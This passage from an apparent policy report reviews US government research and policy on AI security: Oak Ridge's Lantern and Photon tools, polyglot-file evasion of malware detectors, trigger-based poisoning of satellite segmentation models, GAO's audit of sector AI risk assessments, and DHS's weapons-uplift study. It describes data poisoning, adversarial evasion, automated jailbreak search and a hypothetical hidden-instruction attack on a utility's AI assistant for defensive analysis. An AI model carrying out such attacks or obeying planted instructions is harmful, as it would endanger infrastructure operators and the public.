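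Even a well-run elicitation measures only what experts believe. Suppose half the experts put the chance of someone tampering with the water utility's AI monitor at one in a thousand per year, and half at one in a hundred. If tampering would cause $100 million in damage, the expected loss is $100,000 a year by the first estimate and $1 million by the second. More discussion might bring the two groups closer, but only records of actual tampering could show which was right.

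### The Oak Ridge center

Oak Ridge announced its Center for AI Security Research on September 27, 2023, according to a copy of the announcement kept by Friends of ORNL (2023). It named the Directorate and the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate as partners. The center would study weaknesses in AI, develop ways to test AI products, write reports for government and industry, and inform the public. It would begin with cybersecurity, biometrics, analysis of satellite and map data, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research to study AI's impacts*. Kusnezov said the center would "play a critical role" in helping DHS understand the dangers ahead.

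Inside Defense reported that the center's leaders were most worried about the poisoning of language models' training data and the use of existing weaknesses in systems. They were also concerned about deepfakes. Edmon Begoli, the center's director, and a colleague made a video of an invented person by merging their own faces and using Begoli's voice. It took about two hours and cost $10. Begoli estimated that debunking it would take months and more than $100,000, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*. His estimate depends on how much proof a skeptic would want, since a bank that received such a video, for example, could simply telephone the customer.

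### Lantern and Photon

Lantern is the center's software for designing a single attack by hand. Researchers usually test an attack on thousands of images and report its success rate, the share of images the model then gets wrong. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lantern* that a real attacker who wanted to stop a face recognition system from matching one photograph would instead keep changing the settings until the attack worked on that photograph.

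If an attacker tries 20 settings, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. In practice a photograph that resists one setting will often resist similar ones, so the true chance is lower. An average success rate may still make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who tries many settings.

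A Lantern user uploads an image, chooses a model and an attack, and can draw a mask over the part of the image to alter. The program then shows the original, the altered version and the difference between them. It uses an existing open-source library with more than 30 evasion attacks, and a programmer can add another attack in a few lines of code.

Young and colleagues demonstrate it on two tasks. In the first, they tried to make a model label a minivan as a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. They report success, although their text gives the model's answer for the altered image as "minivan", which is presumably a mistake. In the second, they attacked a face recognition model with projected gradient descent. The default attack left obvious noise in the photograph once the permitted change exceeded 0.1. Changing the settings, including how the program measured distance,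 made the noise much harder to see.

These demonstrations show what the tool does but do not include success rates, and the paper lists more quantitative results as future work. Both attacks also edit an image file directly. A traveler at a checkpoint cannot edit the camera's output and would have to wear or carry something with the same effect.

Photon, which the center announced in March 2026, automates the search. It starts with published attacks, refines the ones that work against a particular model, and keeps looking for new weaknesses until the model's performance stops getting worse. Many copies of the program run and share what they find. On Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, Photon can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, and it kept 1,920 processors busy more than 95 percent of the time, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.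 These figures measure speed, and the announcement does not include the names of the models tested or the number of prompts that succeeded, so the figures give little indication of whether Photon finds weaknesses that a smaller test would miss.

### Files with two identities

Oak Ridge's most detailed published experiment in this area started from attacks that criminals and governments had already carried out. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats. A polyglot might open as a picture in one program and run as a script in another. Security software commonly identifies a file's format, then sends the file to a detector built for that format. If it recognizes only the picture, no detector examines the script. An attacker can therefore get past a machine learning detector without knowing its mathematics. In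 an earlier test, four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious polyglots.

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the researchers searched public reports on cyber attacks and found 15 attacks that used polyglots, along with 30 sample files. One group of attacks, linked to North Korea's Lazarus group, began with a Word document attached to an email. Code in the document saved an image and converted it to another image format, which unpacked a hidden script. The code then ran the same file as a script, which installed the attackers' program.

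The team wrote software to produce polyglots like these and used them, with ordinary files, to train a detector called PolyConv. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged files that really are polyglots, with recall R, the share of polyglots that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

PolyConv scored 99.20 percent, compared with 93.32 percent for the best of five existing tools. On the harder task of naming every format in a file, the scores were 99.47 and 83.74 percent. A second tool, ImSan, removes everything except the image from an image file. It cleaned every polyglot in a random sample that the researchers checked by hand.

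PolyConv may perform worse in use. The researchers generated the test files with the same software as the training files, so the scores don't measure how well it would handle a new way of combining formats. Polyglots are also rare. If one file in 100,000 were a polyglot and a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary file in 1,000, its operators would see about 100 false alarms for each real case. The 15 attacks are direct evidence that attackers use the method. The count is a minimum because it includes only attacks that someone noticed and described publicly.

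### GUMBY and models with several inputs

Pacific Northwest was meanwhile studying whether a model with more kinds of input is harder to fool, since a second source of information might expose a false one. Its GUMBY project looked at models that combine ordinary color images with near-infrared, a band just beyond visible light. In *Gumby*, Byler, Bishoff and colleagues (2024) conclude that extra inputs can improve a model's predictions but also give attackers more ways to fool it.

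The same four researchers published a poisoning experiment, *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023). They trained four models to label each pixel in satellite images of Atlanta, Jacksonville and Omaha as building, foliage, water and so on. One model used only near-infrared and another only color. A third, with "early fusion", received both as a single four-layer image, and a fourth, with "late fusion", processed them separately before combining the results.

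The researchers poisoned 10 percent of the training images in three ways. In two, they added a black line or square to an image and relabeled its foliage as building, so that the mark would later trigger the same error. In the third, they left the labels alone and replaced the pixels of buildings with foliage, as if the buildings had roof gardens. The model learned to label that foliage as building wherever it appeared. The researchers also tested unpoisoned models on images with simulated snow and haze.

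| Model | Line: attack success | Square: attack success | Foliage: attack success | Score on clear images | Score in snow | Score in haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 92.1% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Color only | 92.4% | 93.1% | 90.5% | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Both, early fusion | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Both, late fusion | 93.7% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

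Attack success is the share of targeted pixels that the model labeled as the attacker wanted. The other scores measure how much the model's labels overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

All the models were about equally easy to poison. The combined models did worse than the color model in four of the six comparisons and slightly better in the other two, and no gap was larger than 1.3 percentage points. These results hardly support Bishoff and colleagues' conclusion that near-infrared improves accuracy at the expense of security. The foliage attack is more worrying, because it barely changed the models' overall accuracy and their owner would have little reason to suspect anything. Still, 10 percent of this training set is about 2,200 images, and an attacker would need a way to get that many into it.

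The weather made much more difference. Early fusion scored 0.65 in snow, against 0.46 for color alone. Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test, since the researchers made the simulated snow and haze weaker in near-infrared to match real conditions. A model may also make little use of an input it receives. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, measured this by giving each image the near-infrared layer of another image and recording how far accuracy fell. Late fusion relied more on near-infrared than early fusion did in models that identified types of aircraft, but less in models that labeled pixels, though the team had trained only one pixel-labeling model of each design. An assessor therefore can't assume that a second sensor acts as a check on the first.

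GUMBY's theoretical part concerns evasion and how an attacker's chances grow with the number of inputs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) supports the general idea by comparing versions of the same images at different resolutions. On one set, the average squared change needed to cause an error fell to about a fifteenth as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. At the lowest resolution, forcing one particular wrong answer took 3.8 times as much change as causing any error. At the highest, it took about 2.2 times as much. But higher resolution mostly adds finer detail of the same scene, while a new sensor can add independent information, so the result does not settle whether near-infrared helps the defender or the attacker.

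### The NSA's center and its laboratory partners

The NSA set up its own AI Security Center in late 2023 to protect AI in national security systems and at defense contractors. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's technical journal, The Next Wave, describes the center's first year. Its staff look for weaknesses in AI systems, share information about threats with companies and other agencies, and promote secure ways of building AI. National laboratories supply some of its researchers. The center can also draw on foreign intelligence, which no workshop of outside experts could provide. In a fictional example from the journal, the NSA learns from intercepted data that foreign hackers are poisoning a military base's intrusion detector, and helps the manufacturer fix it in time.

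The center divides threats into six categories. Four concern American AI systems: making a model do the wrong thing, teaching it the wrong thing, getting it to reveal the wrong thing, and tampering with it at any stage from creation to disposal. The other two are cyber attacks made faster or larger by AI, and fabricated text, images or sound. Unlike NIST's catalogue of deliberate attacks, the first category also includes accidents, such as a chatbot's invented answer or an operator's blind trust in the machine. According to the journal, some categories have proved more concerning than others, but it doesn't say which. It also says that the center still has to develop methods for assessing risk.

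The same issue covers two projects with national laboratories. Lawrence Livermore worked with the NSA and Johns Hopkins University on detecting text written by AI, which concerns the use of AI as a weapon. Pacific Northwest was one of several partners on an AI system that finds and summarizes documents for intelligence analysts. The main aim of that project was to make the system trustworthy and its sources visible, rather than to defend it against attackers.

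### What reached Homeland Security policy

The clearest trace of the Directorate's study in DHS's own publications is CISA's listing of it. No known directive, purchasing rule or grant condition cites it. DHS's April 2024 safety guidelines for critical infrastructure address many of the same subjects, but SoS-VO's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure* describes their remedies as building on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The guidelines' three categories of risk are the ones CISA had already used in December 2023. DHS staff may well have read the study while writing the guidelines, but an overlap in subject is weak evidence of that.

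The effect of the laboratory research is even harder to trace. Eleanor Byler presented GUMBY at a DHS research summit on June 8 and 9, 2023, which the Transportation Security Administration also attended, so the department had a chance to hear about it. But Pacific Northwest paid for the published poisoning experiment, and Oak Ridge paid for Lantern, through programs that let laboratories fund research they choose themselves. DHS had not ordered either project, and none of its offices had to respond to the results.

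## Risk assessments of critical infrastructure, sector by sector, from 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the lead agencies for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and deliver the results to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 90 days. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and a separate one for elections, which officially belong to the government facilities sector. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the water assessment.

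### What the order required

Section 4.3 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) sets out a series of tasks, each of which would supply material for a later one. The months below are calculated from the order's day counts.

| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, then every year | Sector agencies and infrastructure regulators, with CISA | Assess the risks of AI in each sector and consider ways to reduce them |
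| March 2024 | Treasury | Publish a report on how financial institutions can manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI |
| April 2024 | DHS, with Commerce | Write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, drawing on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| December 2024 | The national security adviser and the White House budget director | Coordinate steps to make all or part of the guidelines mandatory |

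The step in the last row matters most for policy because it was the only one that could have bound a private company. The order also required the Secretary to set up an advisory board of AI experts. A separate provision required DHS and the Defense Department each to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

The agencies had to assess risks "related to the use of AI in critical infrastructure sectors", including how deploying AI might expose a system to breakdowns, physical attacks or cyber attacks. CISA, which had to coordinate the work, interpreted this to cover more than the AI that infrastructure owners run themselves. The narrower reading would have excluded, for example, a criminal's AI-written email to a water utility that owns no AI.

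### CISA's template and its three categories

CISA's National Risk Management Center, which looks for the most significant dangers to infrastructure, held a workshop on November 6, 2023 with officials from every sector. In December, more than a month into the 90 days, it sent the agencies a template for their assessments and a guide to categories of risk.

The template had sections for the assessment's method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and ways to reduce them. The guide set out CISA's three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. According to GAO, the first category covers not only hacking but also physical attacks planned or enlarged with the help of AI.

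These categories sort risks by cause, which helps an assessor choose a remedy, but they can overlap. If an attacker has a language model write a fake pump manual containing hidden orders for the utility's AI maintenance assistant, the attack both uses AI and targets it. A monitor that arrives from its supplier with a backdoor is also hard to classify, because someone attacked it but the utility also failed to check what it was installing. The Energy Department's published analysis has four categories, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*, and the fourth, compromise of the AI supply chain, covers such cases. The extra category seems useful, given how many of the known incidents have involved tampered models and software packages.

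The first template left out the likelihood of each risk, the level of risk, and any link between each remedy and the risk it was supposed to reduce.

### The guidelines of April 2024

All the agencies submitted their assessments on time, and CISA then analyzed them together. The agencies listed about 150 beneficial uses of AI. The most common were monitoring operations and improving performance, with 22 uses each, followed by automating routine work with 21. Detecting unusual events accounted for 19, and physical security for five. Sectors had mostly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated, and they expected to give it more complex tasks later.

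The agencies consistently expected attackers to use AI to expand and improve the cyber attacks they already make. Many of the remedies were familiar too, such as checking suppliers, planning for incidents and training staff. Others were specific to AI, including validating data and models and having people monitor automated processes.

DHS used this analysis, along with existing federal policy, to write the safety and security guidelines it issued on April 26, 2024. The guidelines are organized around the four functions of NIST's framework, which ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarizes. "Govern" means building an organization that takes AI risk seriously. "Map" means understanding where the organization uses AI and what could go wrong there. "Measure" means finding repeatable ways to assess and track the risks, and "manage" means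 prioritizing the risks and acting on them.

At the water utility, governing might start with making one person responsible for the AI monitor. Mapping would mean listing every AI system on site, including the help line's chatbot and anything a supplier had added in a software update. To measure the risk, staff could feed the monitor old readings from known contamination events and count how many events it missed. To manage the risk, they could install a second alarm that works without the model.

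A small utility would need outside help with much of this, because it probably bought the monitor and cannot inspect or retrain it. In a passage that Duo quotes, DHS tells operators to find out where they depend on AI vendors and to agree with those vendors on who will do what. The guidelines give a utility no way to pressure a vendor that refuses.

*Mitigating AI Risk* calls AI risks to infrastructure "highly contextual", and DHS left operators to rank them for that reason. This reasoning has some merit, since a monitor that only advises a human operator is less dangerous than one that controls the chlorine pumps, and the federal government cannot know which kind each town has. But a sector-wide estimate would still give utilities a starting point, much as a fire insurer starts from the average loss for a type of building and then adjusts for sprinklers. The agencies had not produced such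 estimates, so DHS was asking utilities to measure and rank risks that the federal government had not measured or ranked.

The guidelines also remained voluntary. The deadline for steps toward making them mandatory was December 22, 2024. GAO's audit, published four days earlier, still described them as guidelines that operators "can follow". In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had required those steps.

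### GAO's audit of the 17 assessments

GAO began its audit in February 2024, soon after the agencies submitted their work. It checked its list of six activities with experts inside and outside the office, and read all 17 assessments against it. An activity counted as fully addressed if the assessment covered every element of it, and as partially addressed if it covered at least one. GAO reported these totals:

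| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched remedies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The third row has no full scores because GAO wanted four elements: threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. Most assessments covered all but likelihood. Only one gave likelihoods, and it must have omitted another element, since it too received only partial credit. The scores in the fourth row follow from those in the third, because no assessment measured both likelihood and impact.

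GAO gave examples of the gap in the last row. One agency discussed the risks of using AI to run communications networks and said there were multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable, but did not name any. Another listed remedies for attacks using AI without matching any of them to a particular attack. The remedies were often sensible, and included fail-safe systems, a kill switch for a compromised AI system, and tracking where a model's data comes from.

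GAO did not link its detailed findings to particular sectors, because the assessments may contain sensitive information, but it did publish each sector's totals, and some of the details can be deduced from them. EPA's water assessment fully addressed two activities, partially addressed three and missed one. It must have missed the level of risk, since all 17 assessments did. No assessment got partial credit for identifying uses or remedies, so EPA must have covered both in full. The three partially addressed activities must therefore be documenting its method, identifying risks and matching remedies to risks. That makes the water assessment one of only two with an incomplete account of its method, but also one of the seven that made some attempt at matching. By similar reasoning, the assessment of government facilities was the only one that identified neither risks nor remedies.

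CISA was responsible for nine of the 17 assessments because it leads on eight sectors and on elections. None of those nine evaluated the level of risk either, so the omission can't be due to other departments misunderstanding what CISA wanted.

GAO's audit scored whether each element was present, not whether its content was correct. An agency that guessed a likelihood for every threat without evidence could therefore have scored better than one that left the column blank for lack of it.

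### Why the assessments fell short

The agencies gave GAO several reasons, including the 90-day limit, which they described as a significant challenge. Most also had trouble identifying uses of AI, because the technology was changing quickly and data on uses and risks was scarce. David Hinchman, who led the audit, said in the GAO podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024) that agencies were "just starting to keep those records". GAO itself also cited DHS's incomplete guidance as a reason.

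The pattern of scores supports GAO's explanation. Nearly every agency completed the simple tasks that had a section in the template (15 of 17 for method, 17 for uses and 16 for remedies). No agency earned full credit where the template omitted something. Most agencies told GAO they had followed the template. A shortage of time would more likely have scattered gaps across all six activities.

This evidence is not conclusive. The omitted tasks were also the hardest, so an agency with a better form might still have left the likelihood column empty. Lack of contact with industry seems a less likely cause. GAO surveyed the sector coordinating councils, the private bodies through which companies in each sector deal with the government, and 17 of 18 said the agencies had asked for their views.

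GAO is less convincing when it attributes the last row of the table, the failure to match remedies with risks, partly to the failure to evaluate the level of risk. An assessor can write that a second alarm guards against altered sensor readings without knowing how likely such tampering is. The level of risk is needed only to decide which remedy to buy first. The section missing from the template is a simpler explanation for the failure.

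CISA began to revise the process before the audit ended. It briefed the agencies in May 2024, held two workshops in July, and issued a new template in August. The template required agencies to define threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, to match remedies to specific uses of AI, and to describe effects that might spread from one sector to another. It also introduced a quantitative element, for which agencies could use percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template closed most of the gaps but still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. CISA officials told GAO that a November 2024 DHS framework on responsibilities for keeping AI in infrastructure safe covered impact but not likelihood.

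### How likelihood can reverse a ranking

Suppose the water utility has to rank altered sensor readings against an AI-written email. This time the email lets a criminal group into the network to lock the utility's computers and demand a ransom. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Altered readings | AI-written email |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | $20 million | $2 million |
| Rank by impact alone | First | Second |
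| Likelihood per year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Level of risk | $10,000 per year | $100,000 per year |
| Rank by level of risk | Second | First |

The altered readings would have ten times the impact of the email, but the email is so much more likely that its overall risk is ten times greater. An assessment like those the agencies submitted in January 2024, which included impacts but not likelihoods, would have wrongly ranked the altered readings as the greater threat.

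The order matters when the utility decides how to spend money. Suppose it has $30,000 a year for one remedy. A second alarm would prevent all the harm from altered readings and save an average of $10,000 a year. Better login security would stop half of the ransom attacks and save an average of $50,000 a year. By this measure, only the login security is worth the money.

A town council might reasonably buy the alarm anyway. The calculation treats one loss of $20 million as equal to ten losses of $2 million, but the larger loss might bankrupt the town, and contaminated water might kill people. The council could therefore give catastrophes extra weight. It would still want to know that it was paying $30,000 to avoid an average loss of $10,000, which it could not work out without estimating how likely the loss was.

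### Whether anyone can estimate the likelihood of a new attack

One objection is that the likelihoods in the table are made up, and that a real assessment would have to make them up too. CISA officials warned GAO that the shortage of historical data might last. For example, nobody has a count of attacks on AI monitors at water utilities comparable to the counts of house fires that insurers can use.

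Attackers, unlike floods, also choose their targets. A criminal group that can no longer get past the utility's logins may turn to the monitor instead. Any estimate also becomes outdated quickly as AI models improve, and in November 2026 GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the cyber abilities of generative AI. A figure such as "1 in 2,000" may therefore do harm, because people will take it for a measurement and plan around it.

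These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but they do not justify leaving likelihood out. To rank the two threats, the utility doesn't need to know how likely the altered readings are. It needs to know only whether they are likely enough to matter more than the email. That happens when

p × $20 million > (1/20) × $2 million

where p is the yearly likelihood of the altered readings. The threshold is 1 in 200. An engineer who has no idea whether the true figure is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000 may still be confident that it is below 1 in 200. And a utility that refuses to estimate anything, but buys the alarm first to reduce its expected losses, is acting as if the figure were higher than that.

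Assessors can also express uncertainty by giving each likelihood as a range. Suppose they put the altered readings between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 per year, and the email between 1 in 40 and 1 in 10. The first risk is then between $2,000 and $40,000 a year, and the second between $50,000 and $200,000. The ranges do not overlap, so the email is the larger risk even though the likelihood of altered readings is uncertain by a factor of 20. If the upper limit for altered readings were 1 in 100 instead, that risk could be as high as $200,000, and either risk could be the larger. The assessors would then know that the likelihood of altered readings was worth more research.

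An absence of incidents gives some information about how likely an attack is. Suppose n utilities each run an AI monitor for a year and none suffers an attack. If attacks are independent and every utility has the same annual probability p of suffering one, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. Three years without an attack at 1,000 utilities amount to 3,000 utility-years, so the limit is about 1 in 1,000. This would be enough to rank the altered readings below the email. The method fails if nobody would have noticed the attacks, or if attackers have only just become interested. It also requires a count of the utilities that use such monitors, which sector assessments could collect.

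An ordinal scale ranks risks in bands such as low, medium and high, without implying precision. CISA's August 2024 template accepted such rankings as well as percentages. But a scale with wide bands can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose an impact counts as medium from $1 million to $10 million and as high above that, and an annual likelihood counts as medium from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. One threat would cost $9 million and has a likelihood of 1 in 60, while another would cost $11 million and has a likelihood of 1 in 900. Both likelihoods are medium, so the second threat ranks higher because of its impact, even though its expected loss is about $12,000 a year, compared with $150,000 for the first. Assessors can limit this problem by defining each band in numbers and checking cases near the edges.

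None of these methods deals fully with an attacker who adapts. The best an assessor can do is make conditional estimates and revise them regularly. For example, an assessor could give one likelihood for altered readings with the utility's current logins and another for after the utility has improved them. The annual schedule in Order 14110 would have suited these revisions well.

On balance, the objection is a reason to use wide ranges and explain the reasoning. One agency did include likelihoods within the original 90 days, though there is no way to judge their quality without the assessment itself. DHS did not defend the omission, and in its reply to GAO it promised guidance that would include "consequence and likelihood scoring".

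### The recommendation since December 2024

GAO's single recommendation was that the Secretary of Homeland Security quickly update the guidance and template to fill the gaps and share the result with all the sector agencies. GAO specified all the agencies because CISA had planned a November 2024 workshop for the sectors it leads but had not said whether the other agencies would get the improvements.

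DHS agreed on December 2, 2024 and set itself a deadline of March 31, 2025. The second round of assessments was due two months earlier, at the end of January. DHS wrote that it had already reviewed the new scoring framework at a workshop and would keep discussing it with the agencies, so the agencies might have had a working version in time. On January 20, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which had required the annual assessments. Neither GAO's later updates nor any other public record shows whether the agencies completed the second round.

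GAO's most recent update lists the recommendation as open as of July 2026. DHS now expects to finish by March 31, 2027, two years later than it first promised. It attributes the delay to a pause in carrying out National Security Memorandum 22, President Biden's April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, Memorandum 22 replaced a directive more than a decade old as the basis of national policy. It also called for a national risk management plan every two years.

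DHS attributes the pause to Executive Order 14239 of March 18, 2025, in which President Trump declared that preparedness is best "owned and managed at the State, local, and even individual levels". Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* explains that the order calls for a broad review of federal infrastructure policy. DHS told GAO that no sector-specific risk assessments can proceed until the memorandum has been reviewed. CISA would then take the matter up again with the sector agencies "as appropriate". The order assigned the national security adviser to draft new policy documents, which the Congressional Research Service found were still unavailable in March 2026.

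This explanation makes some practical sense, because an agency that may soon lose its sector, or see much of its work pass to the states, has little reason to begin a long study. It is weaker legally, because the duty to assess sector risks is also in a law that Congress passed in January 2021, and an executive order cannot repeal a law. The explanation also does not fully address GAO's request that DHS improve its guidance and template. CISA could add a likelihood column and instructions for filling it in while the review continues, so the form would be ready when the assessments resumed.

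A new round of assessments would also have to replace some of the arrangements used for the first. On March 13, 2025, DHS ended those that had supported the government's partnerships with infrastructure companies since 2006, including the legal framework for confidential talks. Companies are unlikely to describe weaknesses in their AI systems if competitors or attackers might read what they say. Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that DHS proposed a replacement in July 2026, after criticism from experts and infrastructure operators.

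There are few signs that the AI assessments have become more urgent for either GAO or DHS. GAO's letter to the Secretary of July 20, 2026, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), counts 507 open recommendations for the department, 39 of them priorities, and its discussion of cybersecurity does not mention the AI assessments. DHS does have a good record over longer periods, having carried out 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. But CISA's new strategic plan, published in October 2026, mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

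## The assessment of AI and weapons of mass destruction, 2024

Executive Order 14110 also gave DHS 180 days to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the law firm Brownstein, the department had to consult the Energy Department and the White House science office. The assessment was about AI as an attacker's tool. It covered attacks on AI systems mainly because someone might steal a model and misuse it.

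DHS assigned the assessment to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, a unit about five years old that worked to prevent and detect attacks with such weapons. The office delivered its report in late April 2024, and DHS (2024) announced it on April 29. The department published the full 24-page report on June 21, according to MeriTalk.

### Whom the office consulted

Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led the office, told FedScoop (*DHS official*) that her staff spoke to all the major model developers and to many think tanks and academic organizations. MeriTalk also lists the Energy Department and outside evaluators of AI models among those consulted. The public accounts name no national laboratory, though laboratory scientists may have contributed through the Energy Department.

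The office gathered the opinions of people who knew the field, much as the Directorate's 2023 workshop had, and its method had the same weakness in assessing likelihood. The AI companies knew their models better than anyone else, but they also had a direct interest in the outcome because they would bear much of the cost of new rules.

The order covered four kinds of weapon, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Callahan told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that AI was further along in those sciences and that some models already contained relevant information. Research on radiological and nuclear weapons is often kept on closed or classified networks, and the Energy Department was writing a separate classified report on nuclear threats.

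### Uplift

Uplift is the extra progress a person makes with AI, compared with what the same person could do with ordinary sources such as search engines, textbooks and colleagues. For a task that either succeeds or fails, it is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with AI and ordinary sources) − P(success with ordinary sources alone)

A weaker model that gets someone past the step where most people give up may provide much more uplift than a chatbot that answers every question in an examination correctly, if all of those answers are in a library.

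Building a weapon takes several steps, and failure at any of them ends the project. In a hypothetical example, an untrained person has a 1 in 10 chance of understanding the problem, then a 1 in 10 chance of finding a workable design, and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. The chance of completing all three steps is 1 in 100,000. If AI raises the first two chances to 1 in 2 but doesn't change the third, the overall chance becomes 1 in 4,000.

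That is 25 times higher, yet the uplift is only 0.00024. Both figures are correct, so people can quote whichever supports their view of the risk from AI. Which one matters more depends largely on how many people would try.

Uplift also depends on who is using the AI. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished two dangers. General-purpose language models can give more people relevant knowledge, while specialized biological tools may extend what experts can do. A safeguard against one danger may do little about the other. For example, a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions does not stop a specialist who already knows the answers.

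The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI on a harmless task that requires skills similar to those used in weapons work. Graders score the results without knowing who had AI.

Such trials need to be large. If 5 of 50 people succeed without AI and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the standard error is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain the result. Even a large trial would leave some doubt, because volunteers working for an afternoon are a poor guide to what a determined group could do in a year.

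The public accounts of the DHS assessment do not mention a trial of this kind. Elsewhere in the government, Energy Department experts tested commercial models on nuclear subjects, and GAO staff later tested chatbots on attack planning.

### What the office asserted and what it measured

Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the office's central warning that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks". Attackers might become better at both conceiving and carrying out an attack. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the office argued AI lowers the barrier to experiments that design new molecules. The office also found that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, produced made-up results, or relied on doubtful data, but it expected further development to make the models more accurate.

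High failure rates probably protect the public more from novices than from experts, because a beginner may waste months on a bad suggestion that an experienced chemist can recognize and discard. This protection weakens as models improve, so failure rates found in early 2024 are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Researchers can measure a failure rate, but the public accounts don't include one or name the models. They report the other findings as judgements, without success rates or estimates of likelihood. Callahan told Nover that any threat from weapons of mass destruction was "low probability, but high impact", which is a reasonable description but too vague to show how much AI had changed the probability.

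Callahan came closest to describing the size of the uplift when she told FedScoop that people compared ChatGPT to having "an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder". Some expected later models to be more like a graduate student. The comparison shows that the benefit depends on the user, since a student's help is worth more to someone who has never studied biology than to a professor. However, Callahan did not present this analogy as a test result.

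She was more confident that making a weapon remained physically hard, even for someone with a design. She estimated that AI might help people move from computer work to physical production in three to five years. Javed Ali, a former White House counterterrorism official, similarly told Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, that he expected AI to help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture, especially for nuclear weapons.

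The office did identify cloud laboratories as one way around these obstacles. These labs carry out experiments for customers who send instructions remotely, and they might let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center also conclude that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. If they are right, uplift in the earlier steps becomes more dangerous. In the invented example above, if the chance of production rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the overall chance with AI would be 1 in 400.

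### Gaps in existing rules

Defense One quotes the office's conclusion that "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not.

The reasoning is easiest to see as a product. If n people have the skill to do something dangerous, a fraction q of them would try it, and a gap in the rules lets through a fraction g of those who try, then the number who get through is

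n × q × g

If AI makes n ten times larger and the other two stay the same, ten times as many people get through the gap. Closing it then prevents ten times as much harm, so a rule that was not justified before AI might be justified now. This is a sound reason to review old rules, but it doesn't show how large n has become. In its published warning, the office said only that the likelihood "could increase".

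Callahan herself mentioned one gap, the loss of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a CISA program for securing dangerous chemicals. Congress had let the program lapse in 2023, and she told Nover that it would be great to have it back.

The office also saw a broader problem in the lack of an overall US legal framework for overseeing AI research and development, and thought that dividing the work among agencies could make it harder for them to share information. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes this as one of the office's main challenges. In her interviews, however, Callahan saw the spread of powers among agencies as a strength, because the government could use export controls, reviews of foreign investment, and intellectual property law against the same danger.

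Some of these powers look more useful than others. Copyright law might stop a company from training a model on a publisher's database without permission, but it is unlikely to stop someone planning a mass killing. Export controls do little about a person already in the country and using a domestic service.

### The recommendations and later policy

Callahan's office did not seek new regulations at first, and nobody had to follow its recommendations. Later policy resembles several of them, but this is weak evidence that the office influenced it, because others were making similar proposals and large AI companies had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models.

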